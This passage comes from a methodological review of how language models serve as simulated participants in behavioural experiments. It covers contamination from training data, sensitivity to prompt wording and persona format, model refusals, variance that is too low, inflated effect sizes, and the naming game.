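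*The rapid evolution of homo economicus* (Ifcher and Zarghamee, 2018) avoided these problems by assigning lessons at random. Its 276 students played several games for money, read a short text on game theory, and played again. One text assumed that players are self-interested and worked out the best strategy, while a control text explained only how economists represent games. Average ultimatum offers out of $20 fell by 46%, from $8.76 to $4.70, after the first text and by 7% after the control text. The first text also made students more selfish in the dictator game, which it had not discussed, so they weren't just copying a worked example. Researchers can use invented versions of an experiment to check for the same kind of copying in language models.

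Knowing the theory moved these students away from the usual human result. A language model has learned both the theory and the findings about real people, so its knowledge could move it toward that result or away from it.

Knowing what an experimenter expects seems to have little effect on people. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. By contrast, naming the framing experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's score from 0.02 to 0.62. The two tests differ in many ways, but the human evidence is no reason to assume that the name won't affect a model.

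### Models from before the experiments

Ifcher and Zarghamee could compare students who had read the lesson with students who had not. There is no such control group for a modern language model. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, note that telling a current model to answer from an earlier date does not reliably remove what it learned later. A model trained only on old text is more promising. Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, decades before Milgram's study or the ultimatum game.

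If Talkie reproduced the human result in the ultimatum game, recall and learned scripts would be very unlikely explanations, and general habits from human text would become the leading one. A failure would be harder to interpret, because Talkie is much weaker than current models and loses track of long conversations, and because people in 1930 may have played differently. Yakura and colleagues studied how talking to Talkie changed the views of people living today, but did not use it as a participant.

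talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* release includes a modern twin with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation. This is the closest thing to a control group, but the twins differ in more than the date of their text, since old print has its own subjects, style and scanning errors. Later knowledge can also enter after pretraining. The developers took Talkie's instruction examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then used another language model to judge its replies.

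### Surprise and internal activity

One check on such a model is how well it predicts text from before and after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures this in bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Talkie's base version scored 1.138 on earlier text and 1.605 on later text, an increase of 41%. The increase was 42% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has a 2023 cutoff. Talkie predicts later text less well, as it should, but an average over many documents could easily hide a few accounts of a famous experiment in the training data.

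Barrie and Törnberg suggest measuring how well a model predicts the text of the experimental prompt. If it predicts the textbook instructions much better than it predicts new instructions of similar length and difficulty, it has probably seen something like them before. But plain wording is also easier to predict, and familiarity with the instructions doesn't show that the model used the published result.

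They also suggest looking inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates the model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) used one on Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, as it played the responder in an ultimatum game. The most active features included one for game theory and, ranked lower, one for "experimental procedures and participant tasks in research studies".

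One would expect this if the model recognised an experiment. But the prompt described a proposer, an offer and a payoff, so a feature for game theory might become active even if the model had no memory of the published study. A feature's activity also doesn't show that it influenced the model's decisions, a distinction that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes in its title. Fan and colleagues were not testing for contamination. To do that, they would have had to suppress the features for research studies and check whether the model accepted different offers.

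Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, came closer to a causal test in the prisoner's dilemma. Three models from 2024, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round when they had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers changed the prompt piece by piece. Removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs made no difference, but replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels ended the automatic cooperation.

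In the smaller Llama-3-8B, they also found a pattern of internal activity that controlled the choice. Setting its strength at a single layer could move the model from certain defection to almost certain cooperation. The effect of the labels suggests that the larger models were responding to the ordinary meaning of "cooperate" rather than recognising the game from its payoffs. They could still have been following a learned script, because textbooks on the prisoner's dilemma also use the words "cooperate" and "defect".

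## How wording, personas and refusals change the result

Researchers who adapt a human study for language models have to choose which action to list first, how to lay out a persona and what to call the game. Any of these choices can change the result, even if the model has never read about the experiment. Whether the change discredits the result depends on the information in the new prompt.

Some prompt changes only present the same information differently. Changing "cooperate or defect" to "defect or cooperate" tells an agent nothing new about the game, its partner or the payoffs. If its behaviour changes anyway, the original result came partly from word order, which is a flaw. Other changes add information. An agent told to care only about its own points has a reason to cooperate less, so a change in behaviour is expected. The original finding may still be sound, but it holds only under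 certain conditions.

### What moved the SILICA models

Bin Tareaf found that presenting the same information differently significantly changed the SILICA models' behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content or the running conditions did so in 56 of 111.

Some of the eight shifts are very large. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85% of its choices in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and swapping the order of the two actions lowered that rate by 58 percentage points. The same swap lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate by 40 points. In the naming game, groups of Microsoft's Phi-3 agents settled on a shared name in 90% of runs when a sentence described their persona, and in none when a table did.

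The other 63 comparisons don't prove that the models were stable. Each altered set-up had only ten runs, and Bin Tareaf applied a strict correction for the number of tests, so moderate shifts could go unnoticed. However, the count leaves out the perfectly stable comparisons, in which every run gave the same result.

One change of content, a self-interested persona, ended cooperation completely in Google's Gemma-2 and in Qwen3-8B, which looks like an appropriate response. The same persona's effect on Llama-3.1-8B in the naming game is harder to justify, because groups went from never agreeing on a name to always agreeing. Agents earn points for matching whether or not they are selfish, so they had the same reason to agree without the persona.

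Bin Tareaf considers sensitivity to content defensible, but the group of 56 also includes changes that give the agent no information about the game, such as a lower temperature. When Qwen3-8B was asked to reason step by step before answering, it went from always cooperating to almost never cooperating, a drop of 99 points. The request changes how the model arrives at its answer, so a company that deploys an agent with reasoning switched on learns little from an experiment run without it.

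### Persona formatting in newer models

The SILICA models are small, but larger commercial models can be just as sensitive. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with thirty runs per condition. Every agent had the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. They also varied the framing of the game and the format in which agents saw past rounds. The results table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

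| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. The persona's format had a significant effect in all four models, but the format of past rounds had a significant effect only in GPT-5.2.

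Tests with scripted opponents would not have predicted these numbers. Against four fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move, switching from paragraph to list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points, compared with 75 when two copies played each other. Switching from paragraph to table shifted it by 59 points against the fixed strategies but only one point between copies. Perhaps two copies that both start by cooperating continue because neither defects first, but the experiment does not test this.

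A model can also pass one robustness check and fail another. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests based on game theory, found that randomising the order of options lowered the scores of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet by only 3 to 6 points. GPT-5.2 therefore seems fairly robust to option order but extremely sensitive to the layout of a persona. Many experiments don't test for order effects at all. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, always lists option A before option B and acknowledges that the effect of order remains unresolved.

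In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used five personas and wrote five equivalent versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the persona's description, the instructions, the question and the answer symbols. Two equivalent prompts typically produced answers half a step to a full step apart on a five-point scale. In most models, the instructions and answer symbols mattered more than the phrasing of the persona or the question. For many questions, even in the largest models tested, these supposedly neutral choices explained more of the variation than the persona did. The persona descriptions may have included too little about the traits being measured, which would make wording look more important than it is.

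### When a new wording is also new information

Presentation and content are not always easy to separate. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) cites earlier work by Gui and Toubia in which changing a product's price in the prompt also changed the kind of customer the model simulated. Similarly, putting a persona in a table instead of a paragraph might suggest a technical or competitive setting, even though the facts are the same.

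Researchers disagree about whether framing changes a game's content or only its presentation. Bin Tareaf treats a moralised version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the actions are labelled as acting fairly and exploiting, as a change of content because it adds a judgement. Ye and colleagues class it as a change of presentation because the game stays the same. More usefully, they then ask whether the change has a counterpart in human behaviour or social theory. If it does, researchers can use the sensitivity to learn under which conditions the finding holds. If it doesn't, the finding depends on arbitrary choices in how the simulation was built.

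Framing affects people too. In an experiment that Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published in 2004, people played the same prisoner's dilemma as either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game", and about twice as many cooperated when it was called the "Community Game". The name gave them a clue about what the other player would do. Models also respond to such clues. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reanalyses published results for three models in four games and estimates that cooperation is 31 percentage points higher when the story is about sharing with friends than when it is about business. This estimate already includes a 30% reduction for caution.

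People respond to the name of a game, so a model whose choices didn't change with the name would be a worse stand-in for them. The size of the change also has to match. But this doesn't justify changes caused by putting the persona in a table, because human participants don't receive a persona in any format.

Ye and colleagues also consider the objection that every empirical method is sensitive to arbitrary choices. They agree, but reply that other fields have developed routines for dealing with this sensitivity. Survey researchers, for instance, give each half of a sample a different wording of the same question.

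### No neutral prompt

Brucks and Toubia tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, all now old models, to look for a wording that introduces no bias. They showed the model three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of two sets was closer to the third. Because they had drawn the sets at random, neither answer should have won more often overall. They tested 32 versions of the prompt, which varied the order, the labels, the question and whether the model had to explain its answer.

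GPT-4 chose B 92% of the time when the sets were labelled A, B and C and the prompt asked which was closer to A, which is probably the most natural version of the question. Telling it that the order and labels were random made almost no difference. Replacing the letters with symbols weakened the preference for a label but strengthened the preference for the first option. Asking for an explanation reduced both preferences but did not remove them. The least biased prompt for GPT-4 was not the least biased for Llama 3.1, so a prompt that works well for one model can't be assumed to work well for another.

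Using all 32 versions and taking the majority answer worked. The two sets then won equally often, because every advantage of position or label in one version was reversed in another. An experimenter can do the same with two actions in a game by running both orders and averaging the results. The wording of a whole scenario can't be fully balanced, because there is no complete list of alternative wordings.

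### Wordings as a random sample

The alternative is to treat wordings as a sample from a larger population, as researchers do with participants. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) asked simulated shoppers about buying sneakers, using 50 paraphrases of the same message, and split the paraphrases into two halves. Because both halves conveyed the same message, a test at the 5% level should have found a difference about 5% of the time. Standard tests, which don't treat wordings this way, could find one more than 80% of the time. A paraphrase that makes one simulated shopper keener to buy tends to have the same effect on the others, so the shoppers are not independent observations.

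A made-up example shows how to separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of wording. A researcher wants to know whether agents cooperate more if they can exchange a message before the game. The researcher writes six versions of the instructions, runs each version 100 times with messages and 100 times without, and records whether one agent cooperates.

| Wording | Without messages | With messages | Difference |
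|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 60% | +24 |
| 2 | 71% | 73% | +2 |
| 3 | 45% | 63% | +18 |
| 4 | 58% | 48% | −10 |
| 5 | 30% | 36% | +6 |
| 6 | 60% | 68% | +8 |
| Average | 50% | 58% | +8 |

If the researcher ignores which wording each run used and pools 600 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 13.6 points, so messages appear to help.

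But there are only six observations for judging whether messages help in general, not just with these six texts. The differences in the last column have a standard deviation of 12, so the standard error of their average is 12 divided by the square root of six, or 4.9. With six observations, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors to each side, from about −5 to 21, so the data are compatible with no effect.

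Wording changes both how often agents cooperate without messages and how much messages affect cooperation. Cooperation without messages ranges from 30% to 71%, but this variation cancels out in the comparison between conditions because the researcher used every wording in both. The effect of messages, measured as the difference between conditions for each of the six wordings, has a variance of 144, or a standard deviation of 12 points. Given the cooperation rates and the 100 runs behind each one, chance accounts for about 46 of that variance. The remaining 98 is an estimate of how much the true effect varies with wording, or a standard deviation of about 10 points.

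The variance of the average effect is (τ² + σ²/*R*)/*M*, where τ² is the variance of the true effect across wordings, σ² is the chance variance of a difference based on one run per condition, *M* is the number of wordings and *R* is the number of runs per wording and condition. Extra runs per wording reduce only the σ² term, while extra wordings reduce the whole variance. Ten times as many runs of the same six wordings would lower the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.1, but spreading the original 1,200 runs over 60 wordings would lower it to about 3.0. Helm and Priebe found the same pattern in ten models from the Mistral and Qwen families, where 20 wordings with five repetitions each almost always detected a real difference more reliably than five wordings with 20 repetitions each.

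They recommend a test that needs fewer assumptions. If messages had no effect, each difference in the table could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Six differences allow 64 combinations of signs, and in 14 of them the average is at least 8 points from zero. The p-value is therefore 14/64, or 0.22. With five wordings, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, so the result could never be significant at the 5% level with this test.

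The method depends on how the researcher chooses the wordings. Six paraphrases by the same person are likely to resemble one another, so the calculation understates how much other people's wordings would differ. An average across wordings can also be the wrong target, because a company that uses wording 4 needs to know that messages may reduce cooperation with that wording.

The problem extends beyond invented numbers. Bose cites Antonio Pagliaro's study of eleven biases in eight models, in which the prompt's wording contributed more uncertainty than chance variation did for most of the biases.

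### When the persona decides the answer

A model should respond to a persona, because a persona changes the content of the prompt, but the effect can be so strong that the experiment no longer measures anything else. Bose's reciprocity task tests whether models, like people, tend to return favours. A scripted peer makes a burdensome request, in some runs after doing the model an unrequested favour. Whether or not it had received the favour, gpt-oss-120B agreed 100% of the time with the agreeable persona and almost never with a persona described as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others".

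The favour had no measurable effect in either case, but this doesn't show that the model lacks reciprocity, because an agent that already agrees every time cannot agree more often after a favour. Without a persona, there was room for an effect, but its direction differed between versions. In the textbook version, which named the experiment, the model agreed 1.23 times as often after a favour as without one. In an invented version that didn't name it, the model agreed 0.77 times as often.

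The personas nearly contain the answer, since someone who values harmony will presumably help and someone comfortable with disagreement may not. Bose therefore treats them as instructions, not simulated personalities. Personas can also do more than make the model more or less suggestible. When the prompt named the framing experiment, the sceptical persona reversed the usual effect in the disease scenario, from 0.62 to −0.32, so the model gambled more often when the options described lives saved. Researchers who choose a persona because it makes a model bargain more like people similarly risk writing the result into the prompt.

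### When the model refuses

In a minimal-group experiment, researchers divide people into groups by something trivial, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and ask them to distribute points. People tend to give more to their own group. In Bose's version, gpt-oss-120B sometimes refused to distribute any points. When the prompt named the experiment and used Klee and Kandinsky, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona, 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the sceptical one.

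It is unclear why opposite personas had the same effect. Any persona may make the task look more like role play, and Bose suggests testing this with a persona that consists only of a name. Without a persona, naming the experiment raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8% for the painters but lowered them from 19.4% to 10.0% for invented groups assigned by coin flip, possibly because the name made clear that the exercise was harmless.

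Bose almost missed the refusals because the program that read the replies looked for phrases such as "can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model used curly ones. The refusals therefore first appeared in the data as unreadable answers.

Refusals make the remaining answers hard to compare. Bose measures favouritism as the points for the model's own group minus those for the other group, divided by the total, so the score lies between −1 and 1. Among the replies that did distribute points, the average was roughly 0.23 both without a persona and with the agreeable one. These matching averages don't establish that the persona makes no difference, because nobody knows how the model would have distributed the points in the cases it refused. Without a persona, the true average could be anywhere from −0.06, if every missing answer were −1, to 0.41, if every one were 1. With the agreeable persona,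 where few answers are missing, the range is only 0.20 to 0.25.

These are worst-case limits, and the truth is probably less extreme. But a model that refuses whenever it is about to favour its own group would look fairer than it is, and more runs would not correct this. The refusals are also a finding about how the agent behaves, since a one-sentence persona reduced them about tenfold.

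## Whether repeated samples of one model stand for a population

In a human experiment with 200 participants, the answers differ partly because the participants differ. An agent study with 200 calls may have only one participant, a model given the same prompt 200 times, with answers that differ because the software draws tokens at random. Researchers can calculate an average, a standard deviation and a p-value in both cases, but in the agent study these describe one model's output for one prompt, not a population.

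### What the spread of answers measures

People's answers vary because people differ from one another and because the same person may answer differently on another day. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured the second kind of variation by asking 1,052 US adults questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey, and repeating them two weeks later. Participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

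A survey that asks each person once has a total variance of σ_b² + σ_w², where σ_b² is the variance between people and σ_w² is the variance within one person. Repeated calls with a single prompt have no equivalent of σ_b². At best, they resemble one person answering the same question many times without remembering the previous answers. Even this comparison overstates the similarity, because the experimenter can change the spread of the model's answers by adjusting the sampling temperature.

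Repeated samples of one model usually vary less than people do. Madden cites work by Bisbee and colleagues that found unnaturally low variance in simulated survey data, and in the wisdom-of-crowds test the middle half of the simulated people gave identical answers. How much less the samples vary depends on the model. When Park and colleagues gave agents only demographic details, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced much less variation than people did, but the older GPT-4o showed little of this reduction.

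### Equal means, different distributions

In a made-up example of what an average can hide, ten people say how many minutes they would wait in a queue before leaving, and a model answers the same question ten times. The table lists both sets of answers from shortest to longest.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
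| Model | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Gap | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 11 |

Both averages are 10 minutes, but the standard deviation is 7.2 minutes for the people and 0.7 for the model. The average gap in the last row, 5.4 minutes, is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. If the wait at a shop is 7 minutes, four of the ten people leave but none of the simulated customers do. At 12 minutes, six of the people and all of the simulated customers leave.

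The narrow spread also inflates effect sizes. Suppose that playing music makes everyone, real or simulated, willing to wait one minute longer. Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For the real people, *d* is 1/7.2, or 0.14, and for the model it is about 1.5. A researcher who used the simulation to plan a human study would conclude that fewer than ten people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect, when the study would need about 800.

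More calls make the problem worse, because with 10,000 calls per condition, a difference of little more than one second would be statistically significant. The test would correctly show that the two prompts produce different averages in this model, but it would provide no evidence that people differ. Madden describes a method by Huang and colleagues that limits how many simulated answers count towards a confidence interval, depending on how well the model agrees with human data. If the limit were 40, making 10,000 calls would give an interval no narrower than making 40.

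In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave models the tasks from nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. The human data came from a large replication project in which several research groups repeated each experiment. The models, which included GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and versions of Llama and Qwen, largely reproduced the results of the original hypothesis tests. But the distribution of their answers often differed from that of the human answers, even for strong commercial models.

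Asking the models to reason step by step brought the distributions closer in some experiments and pushed them further apart in others. Adjusting the temperature and other sampling settings helped more consistently. But to choose these settings, a researcher needs human answers to compare with, and a new experiment has none. Extra randomness also can't reproduce the links between one person's answers to different questions, such as a tendency for people who distrust banks to distrust companies too.

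### When copies judge one another

Some experiments compare each participant with the rest of the group, so a group of near-identical respondents can reverse the result. One example is the test for the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. In Bose's version, each agent stated a preference and estimated what percentage of respondents shared it. Bose compared this estimate with the actual percentage among the agents.

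The agents were repeated samples of one model, so they agreed with each other far more than people would. But their estimates of that agreement stayed close to the modest majorities expected among people. If 90% of the copies chose an option and the copies estimated that 75% would, they would underestimate the agreement by 15 points. In Bose's data, the agents underestimated it in every condition, by 3.8 to 18.5 points.

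The experiment compared the model's estimates with a population of its own copies. The same estimates might have been too high for a human population, so the result isn't evidence that the model has the opposite of the human bias. Bose excluded it from the main findings and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population. The same problem affects any measure that depends on how answers are distributed among the participants.

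### Replicating 156 experiments

Inflated effects also appear in the largest set of replications. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), later published in *Nature Computational Science*, Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 156 psychology and management experiments from leading social science journals. All of the experiments asked participants to respond to written scenarios. They used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, all now old models.

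Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of the main effects replicated. The rate was lower for interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another (46% to 63%), and for studies about race, gender or ethics. The simulated effects were two to three times as large as those in people, measured by Fisher's *z*, which is ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)) for a correlation *r*. A human correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a simulated correlation of about 0.38 to 0.54.

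The replication rate is less impressive than it looks, because the models also produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose half of a researcher's new ideas are correct, and a simulation finds an effect for about 75% of the correct ideas and 75% of the incorrect ones. Half of the positive results would then be false, so the simulation would be no better than chance at identifying the correct ideas.

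That calculation may be too harsh. Cui and colleagues point out that simulated data contain less noise, and some of the human studies may have missed small but real effects. The replication rate also depends on which experiments researchers choose. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication (2024)*, a similar test of published findings on media effects, found that larger original effects were more likely to replicate.

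### Predicting the result without acting like a participant

Hewitt and colleagues instead tested whether GPT-4 could predict the relative sizes of the effects in 70 American survey experiments. For each experiment, the model estimated how people with various demographic profiles would answer after reading each version of the material. The predicted effect was the difference between the average answers. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for unpublished studies, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

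The version published in *Nature* in 2026 adds 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once. The correlations were lower for these effects, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone.

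A model can predict an experiment's outcome without behaving like its participants. An economist may correctly predict that people will donate more after hearing what their neighbours gave, but donate nothing after hearing it herself. Similarly, a model could correctly rank ten ways of making a queue more pleasant even if all its simulated customers left at the same minute. A correlation between predicted and real effects doesn't show whether the simulated answers vary as much as people's, or whether the same kinds of people give them.

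This success is therefore useful for choosing which treatments to test on people. Such predictions can have gaps, though. Madden reports that *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) had some success with experiments in everyday settings but found blind spots around gender, ethnicity and social norms.

### Giving each agent a person's history

The most common remedy is to give each agent a different demographic profile. This makes the agents vary, but a profile such as "a 45-year-old woman from Ohio" contains little information about what one particular woman thinks. Park and colleagues tested several richer alternatives. An AI interviewer talked with each of their 1,052 participants for about two hours, and the participants also completed surveys, five economic games with real money and five published experiments. The revised 2026 version of the study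 uses Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate each person from different combinations of this material.

The table shows how often the agents chose the same survey answer as the person they represented, and how far their choices in the games were from that person's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Information about the person | Survey answers matched | Average error in games |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
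| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| *The same person two weeks later* | *79.5%* | *0.21* |
| *Most common answer, or average choice in each game* | *59.3%* | *0.28* |

The demographic agents did barely better than a method that gives everyone the most common answer. Park and colleagues also repeated a test from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors (2025)*, a study of agents modelled on particular people. The demographic agents agreed more often with an agent that had no information about the person (75%) than with the person they represented (61%). Agents given both the interview and the survey agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the uninformed agent (64%).

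The extra information also raised the standard deviation of the agents' answers from 70% to 87% of the human value. Effects in the five experiments were still inflated, but the median inflation factor fell from 8.2 to 4.9. In the one experiment where people showed no significant effect, the demographic agents showed a significant effect, but the agents with both interview and survey data didn't. Five experiments are too few to show how often this would happen.

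The games are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to replace people with agents in economic experiments. None of the agents predicted a person's choices clearly better than the sample's average choice did. The agents' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money, and giving the agents information about the person didn't change this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without revealing how those values affect their decisions when money or reputation is at stake.

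Simulation also saves less effort when it requires detailed histories, because researchers have to recruit and interview people first. Shorter interviews might be enough. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, agents that relied only on the interview still matched 67.1% of the survey answers.

### Training on human choices

Another remedy for the mismatch in distributions is to fine-tune a model, or train it further, on what participants actually did. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, came 36% closer to the distribution of human answers in studies left out of the fine-tuning. But the underlying Qwen model's pretraining data could have included descriptions of those studies.

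The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues trained on participants' choices trial by trial. In their 2025 paper, they claimed it could predict and simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in language", which drew methodological criticism. The strongest reply to the critics is that Centaur also predicted choices in experiments outside its training domain. Madden praises this test but considers Binz and colleagues' claim too broad, because success in more experimental tasks doesn't make a model a general account of human nature.

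Park and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on the same people. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. The fine-tuned model matched 75.2% of the survey answers, compared with 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was prompted without this training. When they fine-tuned Qwen on demographics instead of the interviews and surveys, it matched only 62.2%, so most of the improvement depended on knowing more about each person.

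In the games, the fine-tuned model had an error of 0.24, smaller than that of any prompted agent, but it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. Guessing a typical answer for each person keeps the error low but removes the differences between people. The model also contributed too much to others, whereas the prompted agents had put too much weight on their own earnings.

Using model predictions alongside human data avoids some of these problems. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* takes this approach because simulated participants are unreliable substitutes for real ones. Suppose a model predicts an average donation of $6 across a large population, but 200 people sampled at random give $1.50 less on average than the model predicted for them. Subtracting that difference gives a corrected estimate of $4.50. The human sample removes the model's average error,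 and good predictions reduce the number of people needed for a precise estimate.

### Whose behaviour is the benchmark?

Most human benchmarks come from Western participants, many of them university students. In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja note that people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies make up only about 13% of humanity but dominate behavioural research. An agent that matches the published result may therefore resemble American students but not people in general. Accuracy can also vary within the United States. Bickley notes that GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

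González Bonorino and colleagues tried to simulate six small-scale societies: the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimané, Aché, Orma and Yanomami. In their most controlled method, a program searched the web for information about a society and selected the most relevant passages. Claude 3 Opus turned these into a cultural profile covering topics such as kinship, values and the economy. GPT-3.5, which is much older than current models, then played the dictator and ultimatum games as a representative member of that society.

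The agents behaved differently across societies, and none of them was purely selfish. Their behaviour qualitatively resembled human data where it existed. However, the researchers acknowledge that the published results may have been in the models' training text. The web search could also have supplied those results, since pages about the Hadza may describe how the Hadza played these games.

In the study by González Bonorino and colleagues, the agents represent each society by a single typical member. Repeated calls can show how much the model's answers vary for one profile of the Hadza, but not how much Hadza people differ from one another. The researchers recommend using the agents to develop hypotheses and test instructions before fieldwork, not to replace the people the agents describe.

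## Naming games: how agents settle on a shared word

A naming game models how a group can come to share a convention without a leader or a vote. Members meet in pairs, and each tries to use the same word for an object as the other. They gain nothing from agreement across the whole group, yet a single word can still become dominant. In SILICA, the emergence of a shared name was the only finding to reach Tier 2, and it is also the main subject of the dispute over data leakage.

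### The rules of the minimal game

Most later work builds on the minimal naming game. As Baronchelli explains in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (2017), this version keeps only the essential ingredients of earlier robot experiments and more complicated models. Every agent has an inventory, which is a list of the words it knows for one object. All inventories start empty. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, makes one the speaker and the other the hearer, and applies three rules:

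1. The speaker sends a word drawn at random from its inventory. If the inventory is empty, the speaker invents a word.
2. If the hearer doesn't know the word, the attempt fails and the hearer adds the word to its inventory.
3. If the hearer knows the word, the attempt succeeds and both agents delete all their other words.

Deleting words after a success is called the pruning rule, and it later became part of the dispute. The table shows how the rules lead to agreement in a short run with four agents, A to D. Its last four columns list each agent's inventory after each step.

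| Step | Speaker → hearer | Word | Outcome | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | miv (new) | failure | miv | miv | – | – |
| 2 | C → D | tok (new) | failure | miv | miv | tok | tok |
| 3 | B → C | miv | failure | miv | miv | tok, miv | tok |
| 4 | D → A | tok | failure | miv, tok | miv | tok, miv | tok |
| 5 | C → A | miv | success | miv | miv | miv | tok |
| 6 | B → D | miv | failure | miv | miv | miv | tok, miv |
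| 7 | A → D | miv | success | miv | miv | miv | miv |

After step 4, the two words are tied. Two agents know both, one knows only "miv" and one knows only "tok". C then happens to draw "miv". If it had drawn "tok", three agents would have known only "tok", and that word would probably have won. Physicists call this symmetry breaking. The rules favour neither word, but a chance event gives one of them an advantage, which later interactions amplify.

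Larger groups go through the same phases. Agents first invent about one word for every two agents. These words then spread, inventories grow, and the group reaches agreement quite suddenly. The number of interactions needed grows as the group size to the power of 1.5, so doubling the group takes about 2.8 times as many interactions, or 1.4 times as many per agent. Earlier models gave every word a weight that rose with success and fell with failure. Baronchelli notes that these weights may be more psychologically realistic, but that groups reach agreement without them.

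### What people do

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, tested the idea on people recruited online. In each round, two participants saw the same picture of a face and had 20 seconds to type a name for it. If the names matched, each earned $0.50. If not, each lost $0.25, although nobody's balance could fall below zero. Each then saw what the other had typed and moved on to a new partner. The researchers didn't tell participants how large the group was and offered no reward for group-wide agreement.

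In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, one name had spread to more than 60% of participants by round 12 and to everyone between rounds 20 and 22. A round here means that each person has played once on average, which takes 12 interactions in a group of 24. Groups of 48 also agreed on a name, as did the single group of 96, whose members typed 120 different names along the way. (Agreement was much harder when people could meet only a few fixed neighbours.)

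Some names might have had an advantage because they were popular or in the news. In a control experiment, participants instead chose from ten common girls' names, listed in a different random order for each person. The results looked the same.

Participants did not have to forget any names after a match, but 95% of their choices were names that an agent in the minimal game would still have had in its inventory. This test is strict just after a success, when only one name is left, but looser when the inventory holds several names, because any of them counts as consistent. When Centola and Baronchelli simulated agents that followed the rules 95% of the time and chose at random otherwise, the groups behaved just like those in the original model.

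### The game with language model agents

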